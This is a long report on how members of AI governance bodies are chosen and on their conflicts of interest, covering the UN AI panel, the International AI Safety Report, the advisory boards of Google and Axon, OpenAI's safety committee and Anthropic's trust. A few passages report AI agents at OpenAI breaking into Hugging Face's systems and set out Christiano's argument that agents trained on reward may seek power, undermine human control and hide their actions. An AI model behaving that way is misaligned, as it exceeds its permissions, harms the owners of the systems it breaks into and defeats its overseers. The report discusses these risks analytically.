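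The list had 19 women and 21 men. The UN's *Panel Members* shows 37 nationalities, with two members each from the United States, China and Germany. Princeton University and ETH Zürich, a Swiss technical university, each have two members, the most that the rule on affiliations allows.

As with the EU's quota, nationality is a poor indicator of where people work. Eight members hold posts at American universities, though the UN lists only two as Americans. Of the eight members from African countries, four are professors in Europe or North America.

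Most members are computer scientists or AI researchers. The exceptions include Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology; Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's rights online; and Bilal Mateen, who trained as a physician. At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the members elected their own co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate from the Philippines.

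### The vote

The General Assembly appointed all 40 panel members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026), from the UN's information centre for Western Europe, gives no reason for Paraguay's vote or Tunisia's abstention.

The American delegate, who had requested the recorded vote, called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. She also said the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and complained of "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the panel, according to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper.

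Only the last complaint concerns the selection, and it has some basis. The UN published its criteria and the number of applicants, but the call and the FAQ give no weights, scores or reasons for individual choices. An unsuccessful American applicant could not tell whether the decision came down to expertise or the limit of two members per country. The objection to the UN's mandate was broader, and choosing different members would not have resolved it.

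Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, whom Russia had nominated. Its delegate warned of a possible conflict of interest, citing his links to Russian institutions, including what UNRIC reports as "managing a leading State-owned bank". The UN's list of members partly confirms this account. Neznamov is managing director of "Human-Centric AI" at Sberbank, so he runs one area of the bank's work rather than the whole bank. He also chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. Because the Assembly voted on the list as a whole, Ukraine could not reject him without opposing the other 39 members.

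Other governments were more satisfied. Mexico's delegate praised the "solid balance" of disciplines and regions. The British delegate asked members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements.

### The Oxford alternative

An early UN draft of March 2025 had two bodies of individuals, an advisory committee of 40 and an expert committee of 20. Ten months before the vote, three researchers connected with the University of Oxford proposed giving the 40 advisory seats to states and leaving the science to a small committee (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*). The UN eventually created a single panel of individuals.

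| | UN panel | Oxford proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Seats | 40 individuals | A council of 40 states and a committee of 15–20 experts |
| Choice of experts | The Secretary-General lists them and the General Assembly appoints them | The Secretary-General's office lists them and the council approves them |
| Experts' term | Three years | Two years, renewable |
| Current ties to industry | Members must disclose them | Disqualifying for the committee if direct or significant |
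| Control of the annual report | The panel alone | The committee drafts it, and the council can amend it and must approve it |

Under the Oxford plan, four working groups of 15 to 20 experts each would have given the committee material on AI's capabilities and risks, its effects, access to it, and its use in development. Up to three members of each group could have had industry ties. Companies and civil society groups would have advised the committee through separate councils. Former employees of companies and governments could have sat on the committee itself.

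The UN panel has to provide both national representation and expertise through a single list of members. Under the proposal, the council would have represented countries, so officials could have chosen the committee's members more for their knowledge. Morse and colleagues pointed to the International Civil Aviation Organization, where a council of 36 states appoints a body of technical experts. They also expected governments to take a report more seriously if they had helped to approve it.

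The council would have given governments political control over the text. Any one country could have added a footnote of dissent, and two-thirds of the council, or 27 states if all 40 voted, could have rewritten a passage that the experts had agreed on. Many governments have an interest in softer wording on questions such as surveillance. The UN's single panel avoids this because its findings do not need approval from governments or UN officials. That also makes it easier to publish quickly, but governments have less reason to defend conclusions they had no part in reaching.

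According to Oweke, developing countries in the negotiations wanted a channel for governments to guide the panel and a larger role in nominations, while richer countries firmly opposed any route for government influence. Both sides wanted to keep large technology companies from influencing the panel. Because they could not agree on detailed rules, they adopted a vague resolution and left the panel to write its own procedures, including those on conflicts of interest.

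Campaigners had anticipated the problem. Article 19's *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue Modalities Resolution* (2025) welcomed the March draft's provisions on balance and disclosure but called the text as a whole too vague. The Global Digital Justice Forum asked for strict conflict-of-interest rules, according to CADE's *Global Digital Justice Forum urges rights-based, independent and inclusive design*.

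### The safety report's advisers

The International AI Safety Report already separates governments from experts, though it gives governments less power than the Oxford council would have had. Britain commissioned the report after hosting the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Thirty countries invited to the summit, including Britain, each nominate one person to the report's advisory panel, as do the EU, the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and the UN. The nominees advise the chair on the content. If they cannot agree, the report can record dissenting views, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024).

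The nominees' backgrounds vary widely. In July 2025, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* listed 28 national nominees, and Australia and the Philippines had yet to choose theirs. More than half worked for a ministry, a state agency or a government science adviser. Brazil, China and India nominated professors, Japan nominated the chief technology officer of Sony, and the United States nominated a lawyer from the Department of Commerce. An official who knows which conclusions a ministry could act on is useful to a report for governments, but may find it awkward to endorse criticism of that ministry's policy.

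Governments nominate the people who comment on the report, but the chair makes the more important choice of who writes it. A British minister appointed Bengio as chair, and he also chooses the senior advisers and decides the report's final scope. This arrangement is quick and gives the writing team a clear line of responsibility, but it makes the choice of chair matter far more than the choice of any adviser.

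The two international bodies overlap. Bengio leads one and co-leads the other, and Balaraman Ravindran, of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, was on both advisory lists. Amandeep Gill, the UN's nominee to the safety report, runs the office that coordinates the UN panel's secretariat. Bengio also sits on the EU's panel. If all three bodies reach the same view of a risk, their judgements are therefore not fully independent.

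### Company posts and donors

UN panel members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. The IPCC's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2024), written for the UN-backed panel that assesses climate science, offers a useful test, under which a person has a conflict if they could secure "a direct and material gain" from what a report concludes. Someone who merely holds a strong view has a bias, which the organisers should balance by appointing people with other views. The policy covers current interests but not expired ones.

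By that test, the clearest cases are four people on the UN's own list of members. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, Joëlle Barral leads research at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta, and Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at Salesforce. Oweke also counts four of the 40 members whose main jobs are at large American technology firms. The EU's rules would have excluded all four. Several other members have founded or run smaller technology companies. These posts are public, but they give the members a financial interest in firms whose products the panel assesses.

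The panel's founding resolution asked for secretariat support "within existing resources". According to a UN transcript, a reporter told Guterres at a press conference that no such resources existed, and he replied that he had no doubt funding could be found. The eventual donors were the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose wealth comes from the technology industry.

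Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, objected that the panel had named these donors without giving amounts or conditions, and had published no declarations of members' interests. They stressed that this was "not evidence of capture". The European Medicines Agency puts individual experts' declarations in a searchable public database. The climate panel keeps them confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. Tucker and colleagues wanted the UN panel to publish full declarations, set up such a committee with rules on when members must step aside, and pool its donations so that no donor's money was tied to a particular piece of work. Virginia Dignum had served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel.

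They also noticed that the preliminary report gave most space to the newest models and catastrophic risk, which some of the panel's best-known members research, and less to the harms of existing systems. Under the climate panel's definition, that would be at most a bias. It is still a reason to look at how the UN chose the members, since a panel with more specialists in present-day harms might have produced a different emphasis. Without minutes or an account of how the panel ranked its topics, any link between its membership and the report's emphasis remains a guess.

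On 21 September 2026 the panel published an assessment of an incident in which AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) describes the panel as independent. On 25 September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) alleged that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed, and reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

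An acknowledged conflict of interest does not necessarily mean misconduct. According to *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026), a commentary on Bengio's various posts, the UN assessed candidates' declarations before nominating them and agreed remedies where necessary, including that a member would step aside from certain work. The process worked if the UN had already dealt with the conflicts in this way, but failed if it learned of them from a journalist. Neither the list of members nor the FAQ includes any declaration or remedy, so the public cannot check which happened.

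Primary documents show one indirect link between a co-chair and the companies. In February 2026 the Alignment Project, a British research fund, included LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded and co-leads, among its first 60 grant recipients. The fund's backers include Anthropic and OpenAI, and OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the £27 million total, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The announcement does not specify which backer's money went to which project. Any influence from the link would be an inference, and there is no sign that the grant softened the panel's assessment of the OpenAI incident, which pointed to lapses in basic cybersecurity.

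### Bengio's British roles

The same grant prompted questions in the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British Parliament, because Bengio was also an adviser to the fund. In April 2025 the government announced that it would pay Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, £720,000 to employ the safety report's writers and other staff, without inviting competing bids. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *International Resource* (2025) explains that the writers had to answer to Bengio as chair, and that only a contract with "Yoshua's organisation" would create a direct link. A later notice on Find a Tender, the government's procurement site, confirms the award and an end date of 31 March 2026.

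Kahl describes Mila as the institute Bengio founded. The department calls him Mila's director in its notice, so the government was buying services from an organisation led by the person who would oversee the work. The government gave a practical reason, and officials recorded that they had prepared a conflicts assessment. Kahl reports that when a member of the Lords asked the government to publish the assessment or a summary, a minister replied that the law required only confirmation that the assessment existed.

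In July 2025 Bengio joined the expert advisers to the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as people intend. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that runs the project, says the advisers "guide the direction and research focus". Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* names Zico Kolter, who sits on OpenAI's board, as another adviser. OpenAI began backing the project only later.

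The first round drew more than 800 applications. Staff shortlisted 101, and expert reviewers and a moderation board then examined the full proposals and funded 60. In October 2026 a second Lords question covered what part the advisers played, what interests they had declared, whether any had stepped aside, and how much LawZero received. According to Kahl, the government answered that LawZero's grant was worth up to £697,756 over 21 months and that advisers had no role in selecting grants. The answer did not address what interests advisers had declared or whether any had stepped aside.

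If the government described the process correctly, Bengio did not help award money to his own organisation, which was the most serious suspicion. Advisers can also make some proposals more likely to succeed by shaping a fund's priorities, even if they never read an application. But the first call for proposals came out on the day the government announced the advisers, so Bengio could have influenced it only if officials had consulted him beforehand. No public document shows that they did. Kahl presents these as questions for the institutions and makes no allegation against Bengio.

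Kahl complains more broadly that each office checks its own decision, but there is no evidence that anyone checks how an expert's roles affect one another. He accepts that no British department could vet appointments made by the UN, the EU or Canada, where Bengio also advises the government. But the British roles all involve the AI Security Institute. It hosts the safety report's secretariat, needed the contract with Mila, runs the fund that Bengio advises and announced the grant to LawZero. It could have examined these ties together without information from other governments, and the answers in the Lords do not show whether it did.

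## Google's 2019 council and Axon's ethics board

Google and Axon both set up outside boards on AI ethics before 2020. Google's board collapsed after nine days over a dispute about its members, and Axon's collapsed after four years over a dispute about a new weapon.

### Google's eight members

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. The year before, the company had published AI principles after thousands of employees petitioned against its work for the US military. Kent Walker, Google's senior vice-president for global affairs, wrote in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) that the council would discuss hard cases under those principles, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning.

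| Member | Field | Post in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Alessandro Acquisti | Behavioural economics, privacy | Professor, Carnegie Mellon University |
| Bubacarr Bah | Applied mathematics | Senior researcher, African Institute for Mathematical Sciences |
| Joanna Bryson | Psychology, AI | Associate professor, University of Bath |
| William J. Burns | Diplomacy | President, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace |
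| De Kai | Machine learning, language technology | Professor, Hong Kong University of Science and Technology |
| Luciano Floridi | Philosophy, digital ethics | Professor, University of Oxford |
| Dyan Gibbens | Industrial engineering, drones | Chief executive, Trumbull |
| Kay Coles James | Public policy | President, Heritage Foundation |

Walker justified the mix by saying the council would provide "diverse perspectives to inform our work". He also wanted it to "question our assumptions", according to ITPro's *Google launches advisory board to help it develop ethical AI*. His announcement included short biographies of the eight members but no selection criteria, so readers could not tell why Google had chosen them over others.

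All eight members served in a personal capacity. James's role was hard to separate from the Heritage Foundation, because it is a conservative think tank with well-known positions and her critics objected to some of those positions as well as to her own.

### The petition against James

On 1 April a group of Google employees published an open letter calling for James's removal. They described her views as "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant" (Fortune, 2019). Business Insider reported that she had called transgender women "biological males", and that more than 500 staff had signed the letter at an early stage. The organisers' final figure was over 2,300 employees and over 300 outside supporters (Common Dreams, 2019). Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Letter from Google employees calling for the removal of Kay Cole James* (2019) credits the letter to 2,476 employees.

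Acquisti left the council during the protest, saying that it was not "the right forum" for him to do this work.

The objection to Gibbens concerned her business, Trumbull. According to the biographies that Google (2019) released, Trumbull worked on automation and data for energy and defence, and Gibbens had earlier managed engineering and logistics for the US Air Force's Global Hawk drone. HealthExec's *Google dissolves AI ethics board just 9 days after its creation* reported that her appointment reopened the argument over military uses of Google's AI.

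According to the staff letter that Boing Boing (2019) reproduced, the person who took credit for appointing James said that she was there to ensure "diversity of thought". The employees called this "a weaponization of the language of diversity" and argued that giving her a seat on the council would endorse her views as worth including in Google's decisions.

The defence has some merit. Google's products affect conservatives as much as anyone, and a council whose members all agreed with the company's staff would have questioned few assumptions. But almost any appointment adds some diversity of thought, so this does not explain why the council needed James in particular. Her views also bore directly on the council's work, which included fairness in machine learning, because an unfair system could harm transgender people and immigrants, among others.

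Google cancelled the council on 4 April. The only reason Google gave was that the council could not function as the company had wanted "in the current environment".

### What the council could have decided

The council had no power to make decisions for Google. According to The Japan Times (2019) and Walker's announcement, it would make recommendations to Google and to other companies and researchers, and a report at the end of 2019 would summarise its discussions. The members were unpaid, as Futurism noted, and were due to meet four times that year. Walker said they could help set the agenda, but he did not offer them a veto over any product or promise that Google would respond to their advice.

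The Google council might have considered large questions, including the use of AI by authoritarian states and whether Google should work on military applications, according to Piper's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (2019). Piper doubted that boards of this kind could make progress on such questions. In a passage quoted in Boing Boing's *Googler uprising leads to shut down of AI ethics committee* (2019), she suggested that a better board would meet more often, involve more people with a stake in the outcome and publish specific recommendations. Google would then say whether it had followed them, and why. Most of these changes would have been necessary even if nobody had objected to any of the council's members.

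### How Axon chose its board

Axon, which was called Taser until 2017, sells electroshock weapons and body cameras to police forces. In spring 2018 it announced an eight-person AI ethics board, saying it wanted a variety of perspectives, according to Police Magazine's *Axon Launches Artificial Intelligence Ethics Board for Public Safety* (2018). Three members came from policing: a police chief, a sheriff and the president of the Police Foundation. The others included Ali Farhadi, a computer scientist who ran an AI company; Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher; and Barry Friedman, a law professor who later chaired the board.

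Axon picked these first members itself, after consulting some of them, according to the board's *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019). Axon also invited people from civil liberties and racial justice groups, but most declined. Some were reluctant to sign the confidentiality agreements that Axon required.

More than 40 organisations, including the American Civil Liberties Union, wrote to Axon's board when it first met. They called its members "well-respected" but warned that an ethics process would have "no legitimacy" unless it centred on people from the most heavily policed communities. They specifically wanted former prisoners and people whom the police had harmed. So these critics broadly accepted the board's members but objected that others were missing.

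The board agreed that it was not diverse enough. Its founding members suggested candidates, and the existing members had to ratify them. By mid-2019 it had 11 members, including the community organiser Mecole Jordan. Three more joined in 2020, including the privacy scholar Danielle Citron, according to Biometric Update's *Axon increases AI Ethics Board diversity with three new members*. Jennifer Lynch of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that had signed the 2018 letter, later served on the board in a personal capacity. The members who resigned in 2022 said the board had 12 members by then, though Schuett and colleagues give 11 and Government Fleet's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022) gives 13.

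Axon's ethics board, like Google's council, could only advise. But Axon had promised in writing to discuss any ethically risky product with the board before launching it, and to explain the algorithms and data involved. The board wrote in its 2019 report that Axon had never refused it information.

In the same report, the board advised Axon not to put face-matching technology on body cameras, and the company agreed. In their resignation statement, members said the board had also persuaded Axon to withdraw a tool for collecting data from social media. The board changed what Axon sold without having any formal power, at least while the company's leaders were willing to listen.

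### The Taser drone

In 2021 Axon told the board that it planned a Taser that police could mount on a drone or robot. Nine former members described what followed in *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023). The board spent more than a year on the proposal and concentrated on the most persuasive use for it. A hand-held Taser had a range of at most 25 feet, so officers facing an armed person often relied on guns. A drone could fire the Taser while officers stayed at a distance, which might save the person's life.

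The board designed a small trial with strict safeguards. A human would make every decision to fire, and the weapon would stay locked until a supervisor approved the shot. Local lawmakers would have to authorise its use, and independent auditors would check any aiming software for bias.

In May 2022 the members voted eight to four against the trial, even assuming Axon would adopt all these safeguards. The minority thought the chance to reduce police shootings, which killed more than 1,000 people a year in the United States, justified a trial in a few cities. The majority's objections were mostly about the police, and better engineering would not have answered those. The country has some 18,000 police agencies, which vary widely in quality. Many do not enforce their own rules, and officers dismissed by one agency often find work at another.

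Later that month a gunman killed 21 people at a primary school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, less than three weeks after the vote, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company was developing Taser drones to stop mass shootings. Schools could keep them in the ceiling, and a remote operator would fly them with the help of the school's cameras. The board had never evaluated this use, and Axon told it of the announcement only shortly beforehand. Friedman recalled in The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) that he "begged" Smith not to go public without consulting the board.

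Smith argued that "the only viable response to a mass shooter is another person with a gun" and that the world needed something better (Fortune, 2022). He told the Associated Press that the public debate about school safety should include his idea (Fronteras Desk, *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*). Wanting to contribute to that debate is a reason to publish a proposal, but it doesn't explain why Axon could not consult its advisers first. Friedman and colleagues also found the plan impractical, because mass shooters often wear body armour and a drone cannot open doors.

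Nine of the 12 members resigned on 6 June. In Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they accepted that they were "advisory only" and that Axon had rejected their advice before. They objected that Axon had now broken its commitment to consult them and had embraced the constant surveillance they had long opposed. Only eight members had voted against the original trial, so at least one of the nine must have supported it.

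Axon paused the project, and the board disbanded soon afterwards. The resignations probably contributed to the pause, but there was a wider outcry, and EFF (2022) also thanked people who had protested on social media.

### Axon's replacement council

In September 2022 Axon introduced an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, with separate American and British groups. Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation* lists 15 members. Two of the Americans, Jeff Taylor and Devon Simmons, have been in prison, and another, Bertha Purnell, lost her son to gun violence. Others are academics, youth workers and campaigners, and none is listed as an engineer or a computer scientist.

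This membership is much closer to what the civil rights groups had asked for in 2018. But the council reviews only "a limited number of early stage products per year". The Markup reported in 2023 that an Axon executive led the council and that its operating principles were not on the company's website. Axon would not say whether it had consulted the council about the drone. The company has since published a report on the council's work in 2023, and Axon (2025) still described the council as central to its efforts to develop products responsibly.

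Meanwhile, the company returned to both technologies that the old board had resisted. In April 2023 it said it still saw a future for robots with "less-lethal" weapons, and that July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones for police and military use. It had not sold a Taser drone by then. Ordinary police drones have since become a large business for Axon. It is to be the exclusive distributor of Skydio's drones to police in the United States and Canada under a $1.2 billion deal (Roebuck, 2026, *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police in U.S.*).

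In December 2025 Axon began a trial of facial recognition on police body cameras in Edmonton, Canada. Smith (2025) explained in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras* that the technology had not been ready for responsible use in 2019. The old board had left open whether better accuracy might one day justify using it, so the trial does not simply contradict the board's advice. But the board had also wanted evidence of the benefits and an open, democratic decision. Friedman told the Associated Press that Axon was proceeding without enough public debate, testing or expert scrutiny (Sentinel Colorado).

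Ryan Calo, a law professor who resigned from the board, concluded that "law needs to be a backstop" when a company's ethics conflict with its commercial interests. Americans still have no such legal protection against armed police drones, according to *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* (Guariglia, 2026).

### Whether better criteria would have helped

Better selection might have saved Google's council. The company could have asked its staff about candidates before appointing them, or published criteria and looked for a conservative with a less divisive record who met them. Some employees might still have objected, but a petition this large would have been less likely.

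A test of technical maturity would have solved only half of the problem. It would have excluded James, but also Burns and Floridi, whose knowledge of diplomacy and ethics the council could have used. Gibbens, an engineer who ran a technology company, would have passed easily, so the dispute over military work would have remained. Even if everyone had accepted the council's members, it would have had four meetings and no assurance that Google would reply to its advice.

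Different selection criteria could have changed the Axon board's vote, since the trial would have won a majority if three members had switched sides. A board with more engineers might have given more weight to the safeguards and less to the failings of police departments. This is a guess, because the former members did not publish how each member voted.

It is harder to see how any choice of members would have prevented Smith's announcement. He had advisers with relevant knowledge and a written promise to consult them, and the board had recently voted against a much more cautious plan, but he went ahead anyway. More compliant members might have stayed on, but Smith would still have bypassed the board. Axon's board needed a power that he could not ignore, such as the authority to delay a launch, which OpenAI later gave to a committee of its directors.

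The choice of members affected what happened next. Most of those who resigned had established careers at universities or campaign groups and did not depend on Axon for a living, so they were free to leave and explain why in public.

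## OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's trust

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust are oversight bodies, unlike Google's 2019 council and Axon's ethics board, which could only advise. OpenAI's committee can delay a new model, and Anthropic's trust can elect most of the company's directors. The two companies looked for different kinds of people. A professor of machine learning chairs OpenAI's committee. He was joined in September 2026 by a leading researcher in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. Anthropic's current trustees come from global health, national security, economics and physics, and none of them is an AI researcher.

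### The first committee

OpenAI's directors set up the committee on 28 May 2024, soon after the company began training its next flagship model. According to OpenAI (2024), four directors led it: Bret Taylor, the chair; Adam D'Angelo; Nicole Seligman; and Sam Altman, the chief executive. Five senior employees also had seats: the chief scientist and the heads of security, alignment science, safety systems and preparedness (the team that assesses severe risks). The committee's first task was the 90-day review of OpenAI's safeguards.

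Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, scientists who had led OpenAI's work on long-term risks, had left earlier that month. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In *OpenAI’s new safety board is mostly OpenAI executives*, which draws on TechCrunch, IT Brew doubted that the new committee would satisfy such critics, because it was full of company insiders. Six of the nine members worked for OpenAI, which supports the complaint. The company also promised to consult outside experts, but named only two, the former officials Rob Joyce and John Carlin, and did not explain how much influence they would have.

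The insiders had a great deal of technical experience. The people who ran OpenAI's safety tests sat on the committee, so they could explain a surprising result or say which tests they had skipped. But they were also reviewing their own work. An employee who thought a launch should wait would have had to say so in front of Altman, the chief executive, who also sat on the committee and had a strong interest in launching.

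OpenAI brought in two more outsiders that summer. In June it appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command until earlier that year, according to ABC News' *OpenAI appoints former top US cyberwarrior Paul Nakasone to its board*. He joined both the board and the committee. His background is more useful for judging whether OpenAI could stop a foreign government from stealing a model than for judging how the model would behave.

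Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, followed in August. OpenAI gave technical reasons for choosing him, citing his research on AI safety, on how well models withstand attempts to fool them, and on automated ways to test this. It called him "an invaluable technical director for our governance".

### Kolter's committee

In September 2024, after the 90-day review, OpenAI made the committee independent. Kolter became chair, and the other members were D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, Nakasone, and Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Altman left. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board*, interpreted his removal as a response to concerns about conflicts of interest. The committee gained the power to delay launches and began supervising the safety evaluations of new models.

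The change largely addressed the complaint about insiders, but it also removed all five employees who ran OpenAI's research, safety and security teams. Kolter was the only AI researcher left. Staff could still brief the committee, but its members would depend on what staff chose to present. Kolter, the chair, studies how models fail, so he could notice when a presentation left out an important test, but no other member was well placed to correct him.

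OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware spent a year reviewing its plans. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, now controls the business, OpenAI Group PBC. The safety committee belongs to the foundation's board, but it oversees safety and security in the business as well.

Accounts of the committee's power differ slightly. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* says the committee has "final authority" over the release of new models. In 2024, OpenAI described a narrower power to delay a launch until safety concerns had been addressed. The difference would matter if managers thought they had dealt with a concern and the committee disagreed. OpenAI has not published any vote in which the committee delayed or stopped a model, so no public example shows who would prevail.

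### Paul Christiano

Paul Christiano became the committee's second alignment specialist in September 2026. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and contributed to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. He later founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center. In 2023 he was one of Anthropic's first five trustees, so he has now helped oversee both companies.

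Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he was joining the boards of both the non-profit and the business. More precisely, according to the OpenAI Foundation, he is a director of the foundation and a member of its safety committee, but only a non-voting observer on the board of the business.

The foundation said it chose him mainly for his technical knowledge, including his experience testing advanced models for the government, and for his willingness to disagree. It called him "an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate" and said it wanted people who would challenge prevailing assumptions.

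In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) said publicly that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and cautioned that the figures were subjective beliefs and did not come from a precise model.

Christiano's argument starts with the full automation of AI research. OpenAI has predicted that it may be able to achieve this within 18 months, and Christiano thinks it could take anywhere from several months to several years. Automated researchers could then improve their successors. If this feedback is strong enough, he expects that six months of it could bring more progress in algorithms than the industry has made since it adopted the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, nearly a decade ago.

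The other half of the argument concerns how companies train AI agents. They reward agents for results, and Christiano thinks an agent trained this way could come to seek power, undermine human control and hide what it has done, because such behaviour can bring more reward. He wrote that recent incidents had made this more than theoretical. Very rapid progress would leave developers less time to fix the problem and make the consequences worse if they failed.

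Christiano took the seat because he believed OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it "rises to the occasion". He listed steps developers could take, including slowing down, sharing evidence about risks and agreeing on common safety standards. He added that he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's practices in particular by joining, and that the world should judge AI developers by what outsiders can verify. His committee does poorly by that standard because its discussions are private.

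A director who says such things on his first day is unlikely to be a figurehead. However, he used to work at OpenAI, and the foundation's announcement does not mention whether he holds any shares from that job.

### His government post

News reports differed on whether Christiano had left the government. He had worked for the US AI Safety Institute and its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, a Commerce Department agency. Axios wrote that he "served" there, which suggests he had left. Financial News (2026) reported that he had left CAISI but was still a senior technical adviser at a safety office in the Commerce Department.

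The OpenAI Foundation's announcement says that Christiano "is a Senior Tech Advisor" at CAISI, so he kept a government role when he joined OpenAI's board, but with narrower duties. A footnote says that in that job he will stay away from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

The restriction protects OpenAI's competitors as well as the public. Without it, an OpenAI director could have taken part in government tests of another company's unreleased model. But it also prevents him from doing much of the work the government hired him to do. NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)*, written when he was the institute's head of AI safety, describes his job as designing and conducting tests of the most advanced models.

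Some risk of influence remains. Financial News reported suspicions that AI companies recruit people from government and universities to shape regulation. Advice on an industry-wide testing standard could greatly affect OpenAI without being obviously "OpenAI-related". The footnote does not cover that case, so whether Christiano would step aside depends on how he and CAISI read it.

### The well-being council

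OpenAI also wanted specialists for its well-being council of October 2025, but specialists in people. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* counted eight members at the start. They included:

- David Bickham, who studies how social media affects young people's mental health
- Mathilde Cerioli, a cognitive neuroscientist who works on AI and child development
- Munmun De Choudhury, a computing professor who studies technology's effects on mental health
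- Tracy Dennis-Tiwary, a psychologist who designs digital games for mental health
- David Mohr, who studies how technology can help to prevent and treat depression and anxiety
- Andrew Przybylski, a professor of human behaviour and technology
- Robert Ross, a former paediatrician who ran a large health foundation

OpenAI later listed only six members, without Przybylski, and did not explain the change.

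The main criticism was that the council had no suicide prevention specialist. Ars Technica made this point in its headline, *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included*, and observed that OpenAI initially seemed more interested in how ChatGPT could benefit mental health than in new safeguards. ICT Health's *OpenAI establishes welfare council for ChatGPT* (2025) explains that the gap stood out because a court case had linked ChatGPT to a teenager's suicide.

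OpenAI could partly answer this criticism because it was also working with a separate network of clinicians, some of them experts in crisis intervention, who tested how ChatGPT responded in realistic situations. But OpenAI had asked the council to help define healthy use of its products, and a suicide prevention specialist would have been an obvious person to include in that discussion.

When the council's members opposed OpenAI's planned erotic mode, one of them cited users who had killed themselves after becoming attached to ChatGPT. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports that this member warned that the company risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The members also predicted that users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that children would get access to the mode.

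There was good evidence for the last prediction. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's age-detection system wrongly classified minors as adults about 12% of the time, and that about 100 million minors used ChatGPT each week. If the error rate held for all of them, some 12 million could have had access. The council was right about the weak point, but the reports do not credit it with discovering the error rate, so its members may have relied on their general knowledge of how teenagers behave.

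The council had more visible influence on smaller questions. OpenAI says individual members helped it decide which parental controls to build first, and that their comments shaped the wording of the messages parents receive when a teenager seems distressed. Altman, however, had announced the erotic mode on X without telling even his own staff, so the company was publicly committed to it before the council objected. OpenAI has postponed the feature but says it is still coming.

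### How Anthropic chooses its trustees

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. Its purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The trust is supposed to make the directors take that purpose seriously. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the trustees hold a special class of shares, Class T, which lets them elect a growing number of directors over time.

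Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023 after a year of searching and interviewing. Anthropic said it had looked for "thoughtfulness, strong character" and a deep understanding of AI's risks, its benefits and how it was likely to develop. The published criteria did not require engineering experience. Besides Christiano, the board picked the heads of the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, and of the non-profits Evidence Action, the Clinton Health Access Initiative and Effective Ventures US.

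Trustees serve one-year terms, and the existing trustees elect new ones. When Anthropic announced Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's appointment in January 2026, it said that the trustees choose new members "in consultation with Anthropic". It did not explain whether the company can propose or block candidates.

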